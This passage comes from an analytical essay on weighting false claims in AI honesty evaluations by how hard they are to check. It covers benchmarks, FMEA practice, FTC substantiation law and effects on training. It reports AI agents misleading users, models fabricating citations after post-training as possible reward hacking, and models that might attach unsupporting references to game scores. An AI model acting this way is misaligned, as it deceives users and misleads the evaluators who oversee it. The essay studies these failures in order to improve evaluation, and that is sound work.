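A tester who wants hard-to-check falsehoods to count for more needs a formula that turns the minutes and dollars spent checking a statement into a score. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### What current tests count

Honesty tests mostly report plain rates. MASK, the benchmark that includes the secret service prompt, is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It first elicits what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. A reply that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and the main result is how often the model lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

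*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six categories of prompt. One tests whether a model will misreport a widely documented fact, which a user could look up in seconds. Another tests whether it will invent or manipulate statistics, which a user might need an afternoon to discover. A lie in either category counts once, regardless of how long it takes to check.

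Tests of AI agents count cheating in much the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor that reads the full record of each run and marks whether the agent broke the rules at any point. The institute warns that its monitor may miss some cases, so its figures are lower bounds. The missed cases, which are probably the hardest to recognise, add nothing to the score.

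*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) can give hard-to-check falsehoods a weight of zero for a different reason. It tested four models that could search the web on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. An AI judge marked each claim in the answers true or false. The judge counts a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and counts every other claim as true. The invented survey figure would probably pass, because no free web page contradicts it. A third label for claims that nobody could settle, like the one in the Japanese fact-checking study, would at least show how many such claims there were.

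The *NewsBench* results also show that plain rates can rank the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 made false claims at a higher rate than Grok 4.3 (4.30 per cent of claims against 3.62), but slightly more of Grok's answers contained at least one (42.9 per cent against 41.1). Grok's answers were longer, averaging 19 claims against 17. GPT-5.5 did best on both measures, with 0.85 per cent of claims false and 8.9 per cent of answers containing a false claim, but the judge ran partly on GPT-5.5 and may have shared some of its mistakes.

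METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates failures by how hard they are to detect in its published list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It picks out five cases where an agent took steps that could have fooled the user "even on closer review". METR adds that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The same incident can be hard for a user to check but easy for the company that holds the logs.

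None of these tests weights a failure by how hard it is to check. The existing weights are for image descriptions (Pang's group at Fudan) and for tools that detect fabricated citations (HALLMARK).

### Two models and five scores

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and make one claim in each answer. Model A makes ten false claims but gives a page reference with every claim, true or false, so each takes a minute to check. Model B makes four false claims but gives no references, so each of its claims takes an hour to check. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a check costs $0.50 for A and $30 for B.

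In the formulas below, n is the number of claims, k is the number that are false, and p is k/n. As before, c is the cost of a check and L is the stakes. H is the harm from one false claim, and d is the chance that somebody catches it.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rate | k / n | 10% | 4% | A |
| Proportional to cost | k × c | 10 minutes ($5) | 240 minutes ($120) | B |
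| Capped, stakes of $200 | n × the smaller of c and pL | $50 | $800 | B |
| Capped, stakes of $10 | n × the smaller of c and pL | $50 | $40 | A |
| Harm divided by chance of being caught | k × H / d | $111 | $200 | B |
| Rates by cost band | k / n within each band | 10 of 100 under 5 minutes | 4 of 100 from 5 minutes to 2 hours | No ranking |

The proportional score is the easiest weighted score to calculate. The tester adds up the cost of checking each false claim. A's ten false claims take a minute each, or 10 minutes in total, and B's four take 60 minutes each, or 240 in total. At $30 an hour, A scores $5 and B scores $120. The score has no upper limit, though. If each of B's claims took a 40-hour week to check, its score would rise to $4,800, even for a user who could lose only $10 by believing one.

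The capped score is what a sensible user loses in the simple model of checking, where nobody pays more for a check than pL, the expected loss from leaving the claim unchecked. With $200 at stake, pL is 0.10 × $200 = $20 for each of A's claims and 0.04 × $200 = $8 for each of B's. The user therefore checks all of A's claims, which costs 100 × $0.50 = $50, and none of B's, which leads to an expected loss of 100 × $8 = $800 from acting on false claims.

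With $10 at stake, the expected loss is $1 per claim for A and $0.40 for B. The user still checks A's claims, for $50, and still doesn't check B's. B's false claims now cost only 100 × $0.40 = $40, so A scores worse. The ranking changes at stakes of $12.50, where B's four false claims cost the same $50 as checking all of A's claims. Above $750, the user would also pay to check B's claims, and B's score would stay at $3,000.

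Capping each false claim's weight at the stakes, using the smaller of c and L, would overstate what a user would pay to check it. With $10 at stake, A would score 10 × $0.50 = $5 and B would score 4 × $10 = $40, so B would still look worse. But this assumes that a user would pay up to $10 to check a claim that has a 4 per cent chance of costing them $10. Nobody would do that unless they already knew the claim was false, and then they wouldn't need to check it.

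The capped score requires more information than the other scores that use checking cost. The tester has to know the checking cost of the true claims as well as the false ones, because the user has to check both. If a model makes several kinds of claim, the tester has to calculate the score for each kind and add the results, since a user might check the model's dates but not its statistics. The stakes also vary between users, so it would be sensible to publish the score at several levels of stakes.

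With cost bands, the tester doesn't have to choose the stakes. The tester groups claims by how long they take to check, then reports in a table how many claims fall in each band and how many of those are false. Claims that nobody could settle go in a separate row. Readers can then use their own stakes to estimate a plain, proportional or capped score from the table. Some bands will contain few false claims, which makes their rates imprecise. If 4 claims in a sample of 100 are false, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent.

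### Dividing by the chance of being caught

The remaining score comes from the economics of punishment. Suppose a company does $100 of harm each time it breaks a rule, and inspectors catch one breach in four. A fine of $100 would cost the company only $25 per breach on average. A fine of $400, the harm divided by the chance of being caught, raises the average to $100, so the company pays for all the harm it does. Gary Becker set out the economic theory of such penalties in 1968, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied the formula to punitive damages in 1998.

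Suppose each false claim in the table does $10 of harm, and users who have ten minutes to check each claim catch 90 per cent of A's false claims and 20 per cent of B's. A then scores 10 × $10 / 0.9 = $111 and B scores 4 × $10 / 0.2 = $200.

During training, however, the trainer rather than the user imposes the penalty, by giving a lower reward, so d should be the trainer's chance of catching a false claim. A trainer with an answer key catches every false claim, so the penalty needs no multiplier, however hard the claims would be for a user to check.

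The user's chance of catching a claim affects the harm instead, because a falsehood that users usually catch does less damage. Leaving aside the cost of the users' checks, the penalty for a false claim that the trainer catches would be:

penalty = stakes × share of users who miss the claim / trainer's chance of catching it

With $10 at stake and an answer key, this gives $1 for each of A's false claims and $8 for each of B's, or $10 and $32 in total. If the trainer relied on raters who caught only half of B's false claims, the penalty for each one caught would double to $16. A tester who scores a finished model normally knows which claims are false, so the tester has no reason to divide by the chance of catching them. Dividing the harm by the chance that users catch a false claim, as the table does, overstates the harm. The division is useful only in training, when the trainer can't catch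 every false claim.

Even there, the trainer's chance of catching a falsehood can change as the model learns. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people caught 59 per cent of the original model's wrong answers but only 35 per cent of the trained model's. The right multiplier would have risen from about 1.7 to 2.9. If a trainer had kept the initial multiplier, the average penalty would have fallen to about 59 per cent of the harm.

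A large multiplier also makes the trainer's mistakes more damaging. If the chance of catching a falsehood is 1 per cent, each one caught has to count 100 times, and so does each true claim that the trainer wrongly marks as false. When Wilde and colleagues reviewed their AI judge, they found that about 85 per cent of the claims it marked as false were false or at least open to reasonable objection. It had no good reason to reject the other 15 per cent or so. With a multiplier of 100, a model might learn to avoid every claim that is hard to check, including true ones.

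The inspection game's paradox about heavy penalties need not arise in training, because the trainer can decide in advance how many replies to check and keep to that number.

### Why the car industry stopped multiplying

Engineers have long combined harm, frequency and difficulty of detection into a single number. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often its cause occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates FMEA to 1949 and writes that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

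Multiplying the ratings can give very different failures the same score. A failure rated 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection scores 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. One rated 9, 8 and 3 also scores 216, although it is more severe and happens far more often. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, gives a more extreme pair that both score 240. In one (10 × 8 × 3), inspectors catch almost all the faulty parts, but any that escape can kill a customer. In the other (3 × 8 × 10), inspectors catch few of the faulty parts before they reach customers, but the parts cause a minor annoyance at worst.

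The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body that publishes the American industry's manual, suggested that engineers should not use the product as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product (AIAG, 2019). In the slides *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019), the AIAG director responsible, explains that the product gives all three ratings equal weight and can't distinguish between different combinations with the same result, such as 80.

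The handbook instead uses a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, with most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. In the version that Barsalou prints, the failure rated 8, 3 and 9 has medium priority and the one rated 9, 8 and 3 has high priority. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to compare the two methods. Among the high-priority failures, 249 had a product below 100, the study's threshold for action, so a team using that threshold would have ignored them.

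Part of the problem is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings doesn't give a meaningful measure of risk. HALLMARK's weights of 1, 2 and 3 have a similar weakness, because the tiers alone don't show that a citation in the top tier is three times as hard to check as one in the bottom tier.

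Minutes and dollars don't have this problem. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, and dollars multiplied by a probability give an expected loss. If the engineers had measured harm in dollars, a death and a minor annoyance would have differed by far more than 10 to 3, and the two failures in Quality Digest's example would not have tied. This part of the industry's experience is a reason to measure checking cost directly instead of rating it, but not to avoid multiplication.

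The low weight on detection is a separate choice, and it matters more for AI. Quality Digest gives the example of a factory where workers lined up a metal part by hand before a machine drilled it. For about $25, the factory added electrical contacts that stopped the drill unless the part was in position. The magazine estimated that this improved the detection rating from 8 to 2, but the priority stayed high because the workers still misplaced parts as often as before.

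Model B could similarly add page references without reducing its number of false claims. Its proportional score would fall from 240 minutes to 4, and its capped score at $200 would fall from $800 to $50. Its score would fall much less under the handbook's table. The right treatment depends on whether users follow the references. The drill checked every part automatically, but a page reference helps only if somebody opens the page. Under the handbook, inspection by people can't be given a detection rating better than 6, however easy it looks. A tester could be similarly cautious and lower a claim's weight only if people in a trial actually checked it.

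### Easy products and hard claims in US consumer law

US regulators consider how hard a claim is to check, but they don't put a number on it. The FTC's 1983 statement makes an exception for products that are cheap, bought often and easy for consumers to evaluate. But evaluating a product is different from checking a particular claim about it. A shopper can easily tell whether a biscuit tastes good, but not whether its flour came from a single farm.

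Other parts of the statement come closer to the idea of a cost for a given recipient. The Commission judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and a supposed cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. When an advertisement leaves something out, the Commission asks whether buyers could find the information elsewhere. It also recognizes that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because a reasonable person may glance only at the headline. Similarly, a correct caveat at the end of a long AI answer might do little to lower the checking cost of a false opening sentence.

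A 1972 Federal Trade Commission decision dealt with who should check an advertising claim. Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn treatment, Un-Burn, "anesthetizes nerves". It had tested the product's safety on people, but not whether it relieved their pain. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, explains the Commission's rule that an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. The Commission reasoned that the manufacturer, not the buyer, should bear the risk that a claim is false. This is also likely to be cheaper, because a manufacturer can test a product once for all its customers.

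The note describes an earlier case, *Tashof*, where the seller could check a claim far more easily than the buyer. A jewellery company advertised glasses at a discount price of $7.50 but sold fewer than 10 of 1,400 pairs at that price. In 1970 a federal appeals court enforced an order that barred the company from advertising discount prices without first conducting a statistically significant survey of prices in its area, which a customer who wanted one pair of glasses could hardly have done.

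How much evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation lists the factors, which include the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true and the cost of developing the evidence. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* (2021) dates the statement to 23 November 1984. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" needs to have the tests.

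A high cost of evidence may lead the Commission to ask for less of it, whereas a high checking cost increases a false claim's weight under the proposal. The Commission has to consider the true claims that sellers would stop making if proof were too expensive. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) describes this as weighing the harm of mistakenly allowing false claims against the harm of mistakenly prohibiting true ones. The two approaches are compatible because the Commission considers the seller's cost of supporting a claim, while the proposal considers the buyer's cost of checking it. For example, an assistant that has the hospital survey open and misreports a figure could have avoided the error with almost no effort, while a user without a subscription would need an afternoon to find it.

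The Pfizer rule also suggests scoring models differently, by counting the claims they make without adequate support. For the invented survey figure, the tester would check the log to see whether the assistant had opened the survey. This would take a minute and wouldn't require a subscription. The score would count a lucky guess as a failure, as the Commission does. But it would work badly for claims a model makes from memory, because the log doesn't show what the model learned in training.

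## Whether evaluations should weight false claims by checking cost

The argument for weighting false claims by checking cost has four premises:

1. Evaluations should rank models by the harm their false claims are likely to do.
2. Checking cost helps to predict that harm.
3. Testers can measure the cost, and find the false claims, accurately enough for the score to be useful.
4. Weighting won't distort training, even though developers will try to improve whatever score testers publish.

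All four have to hold before a weighted score can replace the plain count. Narrower uses of checking cost need only some of them.

### Expected harm and the disposition to deceive

A plain error rate can hide large differences in the harm models do, which would matter to anyone choosing between them. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of 21 language models on a nine-level severity scale. Models with the same accuracy could differ about tenfold in how often they made catastrophic errors, and larger models could be more accurate while their remaining errors were more severe.

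Some evaluations instead test whether a model is disposed to deceive. Suppose a tester pressures a model into saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even though the model knows it is Canberra. Any user could catch this lie, but it still shows that the model will say what it believes to be false. The lie may even be better evidence of the disposition than the invented survey figure, because a tester can more easily establish what the model believed.

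Weighting also makes a test of disposition less precise. Suppose a model tells four lies that are easy to check, with a weight of 1 each, and four that are hard to check, with a weight of 10 each. The hard lies contribute 40 of the 44 points, so the total depends mostly on four events. If the lies are independent and rare, the sampling error is about 46 per cent of the weighted total, compared with 35 per cent of a plain count.

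A defender of weighting could reply that a disposition matters because of the harm it may cause, and that a model that lies mainly where people can't check is especially worrying. But a weighted total detects that pattern poorly, because it could be just as high for a model that lies equally often about easy and hard claims. A tester could instead apply the same pressure to matched claims that differ only in how hard they are to check. If the model lied about 5 per cent of the easy claims and 20 per cent of the hard ones, its behaviour would seem to depend on the chance of being caught, whether because of training or planning.

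Evaluations that help people choose or deploy a model should therefore be based on expected harm, but tests of a model's disposition to deceive should report the unweighted rate of false claims.

### What checking cost adds to severity

Testers who already score the severity of false claims may still need to score their checking cost. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026), which concerns false claims during disasters, divides severity into believability and harmfulness, neither of which measures checking cost. Suppose an assistant gives plausible but wrong doses for two medicines that are equally dangerous in overdose. The right dose for the first is printed on its packet, while the right dose for the second is in a hospital protocol that only staff can open. The two errors are equally believable and would do equal harm if acted on, but a patient can catch only the first in seconds.

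The maze experiments suggest that differences in checking cost affect behaviour, but in the experiments with news articles, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. Checking cost therefore seems to predict harm only where a check usually leads to the right answer.

Testers who score both severity and checking cost could count ease of checking twice. A rater who thinks "a nurse would notice that" may give the error a lower severity, and the evaluation would then reduce the error's weight again because it is easy to check. *Beyond Truth Discovery* avoids this by defining harmfulness as the risk once someone believes the claim. Severity raters should also assume that the claim is believed.

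Deciding whose cost to use is harder when an expert and a novice read the same answer. Even two experts can differ a lot. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot for *DeepFact*, a study of how to check research reports written by AI. They asked a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning to check a report on how such models retrieve documents, and a retrieval specialist to check one on reinforcement learning. Both fields concern language models, but checking outside their own speciality often made people slower and less accurate.

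Averaging checking costs across readers before calculating their losses can give the wrong estimate. Suppose a claim takes an expert five minutes to check and a novice two hours, and both value their time at $30 an hour. With $100 at stake and 5 per cent of such claims false, a check is worth up to $5, or ten minutes. The expert checks and loses $2.50, while the novice skips the check and loses $5 on average. If half the readers are experts, the average loss is $3.75. A tester who used the average checking time, about an hour, would conclude that nobody checks and that everyone loses $5. Testers should calculate the loss for each group before averaging, and publish the separate results if the mix of readers is unknown.

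### How accurately experts label hard claims

Testers also have to know which claims are false, and claims that are hard for recipients to check are hard for testers too. *DeepFact*, published in March 2026, measured how well experts check claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each student had published a first-author paper in the relevant area and wrote research questions about it. AI research systems produced reports on those questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then selected about 40 claims per report, favouring important claims that an AI checker had doubted.

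The researchers also hid claims with known answers among the others. The final test set had 143 of these, including 120 falsehoods they made by altering sentences from the reports. One swapped the findings of two papers. Another changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300.

Working without AI verdicts, the experts judged only 60.8 per cent of the 143 known-answer claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 of them were planted falsehoods. The experts got 56 claims wrong. At most 23 of those errors could have been rejections of true claims, so the experts accepted between 33 and 56 of the falsehoods, a miss rate of 28 to 47 per cent.

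The researchers then revised the labels with a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An AI checker judges every claim and gives its evidence. When it disagrees with the current label, an expert compares its reasoning with the reasoning recorded for that label, and changes the label if the checker's reasoning is better. The researchers then score the checker against the revised labels. They ran three rounds, each with a stronger checker. The experts' accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80 per cent after the first round and 90.9 per cent after the third.

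In the first round, a correct AI verdict led experts to fix their mistakes on 22.4 per cent of the known-answer claims. A wrong verdict led them to abandon a correct answer on 2.8 per cent. On another 11.2 per cent, the expert and the checker were both wrong, and the experts fixed none of those. The procedure works well when the expert and the checker make different mistakes, but shared mistakes remain until a better checker catches them. The experts also saw the same claims several times, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

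The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the test set, the initial labelling took 65.5 per cent of the experts' time and the three audits took the rest. Asking a second expert to label each claim would be a simpler way to catch mistakes, but the pilot suggested it helps less than expected. Second experts from a neighbouring speciality often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

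### How weights magnify labelling errors

Weighting false claims by checking cost makes evaluators' mistakes more damaging, because evaluators tend to misjudge the claims with the largest weights. Suppose a model makes 80 claims that are easy to check and 20 that are hard to check, with four false claims in each group. Each false hard claim has a weight of 10. The evaluators catch all four false easy claims but only two of the false hard ones.

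| | Correct score | Measured score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 25% too low |
| Weighted score | 4 + (10 × 4) = 44 | 4 + (10 × 2) = 24 | 45% too low |

As hard claims are given more weight, the error approaches 50 per cent, which is the evaluators' miss rate on those claims. A plain count gives a lower error because it includes more of the easy claims that the evaluators label correctly.

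The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model makes 16 easy false claims and 2 hard ones. Its correct score is 36, which is better than the first model's 44. If the evaluators again miss half of the hard falsehoods, the second model scores 26 and the first scores 24, so the first model wrongly looks better.

A gap this large between easy and hard claims is realistic. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of numerical errors with human labels on a small sample. The detector missed 1.1 per cent of the most obvious errors and 46.6 per cent of those at the next level of difficulty.

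Evaluators also mark true claims as false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that an AI checker had flagged in answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. In the example above, wrongly marking one true, hard-to-check claim as false would add 10 points to the model's score, more than its four easy-to-check falsehoods combined.

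Testers can estimate their own miss rate by planting falsehoods, as the *DeepFact* researchers did, and correct the score for it. If they catch half the planted hard falsehoods, they can double the number of hard falsehoods they found in the model's answers, which brings the score back to 44. But they need many planted claims to do this well. If they catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and the corrected score from about 33 to 71.

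The weights also introduce error. Difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for watching people check claims, so testers would have to time people on at least a sample. Given these problems, testers can probably distinguish claims that take a minute to check from claims that take an afternoon, but a weighted score for a small set of hard claims could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why each weight needs a date

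A cheaper or better AI checker changes what it costs a recipient to check the same claim. At $30 an hour, 25 minutes of an expert's time costs $12.50. *DeepFact* presents an AI checker that costs $1.16 per claim and agrees with the benchmark's labels 83.4 per cent of the time. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost per claim to 21 cents and the agreement to 76.3 per cent.

Part of that saving comes from accepting more mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system that sends a claim to an expensive model only when a cheap checker is unsure. The system costs about a third as much as using the expensive model for every claim, but it probably accepts about 5 percentage points more false claims.

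Price is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI citation judges whose costs differed by a factor of up to 49 in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* One of the cheapest was the best at deciding whether a source was relevant, and the judges' differences in accuracy at deciding whether a source supported the claim were small enough to be chance.

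New checkers can reverse the ranking of two models even if neither model has changed. With a weight of 10 on hard claims, the two models above score 44 and 36. If a better checker reduces the weight to 3, they score 16 and 22, so the first model, with the lower score, now looks better. The order changes when the weight falls below 6.

A published weight should come with a date and a description of the tools the recipient had. Testers could copy *DeepFact*'s policy for labels, which is to report every result with the version of the benchmark used. To compare an old model with a new one, they would keep the old model's answers and score both models' answers with the same version of the weights.

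### How weighting might affect training

A developer who trains on a weighted score could teach a model to avoid hard-to-check topics, even when it knows the answer. Suppose the model earns one point for a true claim and loses *w* points for a false one. It gains by answering only if:

chance of being wrong < 1 / (1 + *w*)

With a weight of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a weight of 10, it should answer only if the chance of being wrong is below 9 per cent. That threshold may suit a question about a drug dose, but a researcher looking for leads might prefer an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right, with a warning.

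Mistakes by the judge make this much worse. In Leung and colleagues' tests, AI judges rejected most of the planted errors, but they also rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of the citations that supported their claims. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 18 per cent of true hard claims during training. Even a model that made only true hard claims would then earn an average reward of 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 10, or about −1, per claim, so it would do better to say nothing. Leung and colleagues expect overly strict judges to produce models that hedge too much or cite too little, but they did not train any models to test this. Their test also used a single document full of deliberate errors, so the rates may differ for ordinary answers.

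*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that a model can improve its factual score partly by changing what it talks about, and that rewarding usefulness can counteract this. When researchers trained a model with a reward for factual accuracy, some of the facts in its answers became less relevant to the question, and its answers beat the original model's in only 43.5 per cent of direct comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised that to 54.4 per cent, and the model's claims were still far more accurate than before training. The study did not weight claims by checking cost, so this evidence is indirect.

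A model could also make its false claims look easier to check than they are. If testers give a false claim a weight of 10 without a reference and 1 with one, the model would cut its penalty by 90 per cent by attaching a reference to each false claim, whether or not the source supports it.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found a pattern that fits this worry. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight language models. Some were base models, which had learned only to predict text, and others had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more, but did not have this effect on the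 base models.

Naboulsi also trained a program to score answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, largely because they contained more citations. A reward based on the number of citations, with no check on the sources, would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. But the study did not vary the reward during training, so it can't show that such rewards caused the fabrication. The models may instead have been following the instruction to provide sources. Fabrication also did not rise most on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the greatest temptation.

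Testers can time people who follow a model's citations, to guard against citations that only look useful for checking a claim. But a developer would have to repeat those measurements as the model changed during training, which would be slow and expensive.

### Scoring the evidence a model supplies

Another way to deal with these problems is to score models on the evidence they supply. The tester asks whether the cited source supports a claim, instead of estimating how long the claim takes to check. This gives developers a reason to make claims easier to check. Some developers already train models this way. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a claim one point if the cited passages fully support it, half a point if they partly do, and nothing if they don't.

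Recent tests show why the tester has to open the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that wrote research reports with web links. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and over 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 steps to 150, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked, so readers would have had little reason to doubt the claims.

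These rates may be too low. Leung and colleagues used the same method and found that AI judges reject many sound citations. If a judge rejected 30 per cent of sound citations and accepted no bad ones, a measured rate of 54 per cent would mean that 77 per cent were sound. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, and another where the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

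Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, separated claims that the cited source didn't contain from claims that nobody could check, because the link was too general, had changed or didn't open. They tested four research agents from 2025 on reports about large US companies:

| Agent | Source supports the claim | Claim absent from the source | Could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
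| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

A count of claims absent from their sources would put Gemini slightly ahead of Perplexity. But readers could not check 13.1 per cent of Gemini's claims, more than twice Perplexity's share.

Scoring the evidence for a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. The cited source may be wrong, out of date or one of the few that support the claim, so *DeepFact* checks claims against the wider literature. A true claim can also have a bad citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in research systems where several AI agents pass information to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports. About 31 per cent of that agent's errors were statements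 its information didn't support, and the rest were faults such as missing or incomplete citations. A score for evidence penalises both kinds of error, although only the first adds a claim with no basis.

Even so, missing citations make work for readers, and developers can make such gaps less common. When Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5 per cent and the reports did not get worse.

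Testers should also check uncited claims, or a model could improve its score by citing only its safest statements. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracing each uncited claim back to any earlier sentence it depends on and checking it against that sentence's sources. Evaluating a whole report costs between 50 cents and a dollar, far less than timing people on every claim.

### One weighted score or a table of rates

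A table of error rates by cost band avoids several of the problems with weights. In the worked example, the correct table would show 4 false claims out of 80 in the easy band and 4 out of 20 in the hard band. Evaluators who missed two hard falsehoods would report 2 out of 20, but the easy row would still be right. Readers could also see that the hard row depends on very few claims. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read handwritten and printed prescriptions, makes a similar case for counting fabrications in separate tiers of severity, since a single rate can't show whether it comes from a handful of events or many.

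Combining several measures can also hide the one that matters most to a particular user. Han and colleagues publish seven scores for each system, along with the average of the seven. GPT-5.2 with web search had the highest average, at 6.62 out of 10, but scored only 5.57 for information integrity. OpenAI's research agent had a slightly lower average of 6.50 but scored 6.97 for integrity. Someone who planned to rely on the facts in a report might choose OpenAI's agent.

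Tables have their own drawbacks. A company can advertise whichever row makes its model look best, and two models may each do better in a different band. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary, since a claim that takes four minutes to check may fall in a different band from one that takes six. These are good reasons to publish the checking times with the table, so that others can draw the boundaries elsewhere.

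The table is better for a public comparison of models, where readers have different skills and stakes. It also suits a developer comparing two versions of a model, because it shows whether errors have become rarer overall but more common among claims that users can't easily check.

A weighted score suits an organisation that must make one decision for a known group of users. A hospital choosing an assistant for its managers could measure how long those managers take to check typical claims, estimate the loss a mistake would cause, and calculate each model's expected loss. It would also need to try other plausible weights and miss rates to see whether the choice changed.

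In training, a developer with reliable answers can reward accuracy and sound evidence, and use the table to see whether the remaining errors are getting harder to catch. Leaving checking times out of the reward avoids giving the model an incentive to make claims look quicker to check than they are. A developer without reliable answers can't solve the problem by adding weights, because they would give the most weight to the judge's mistakes on claims it is least able to assess.
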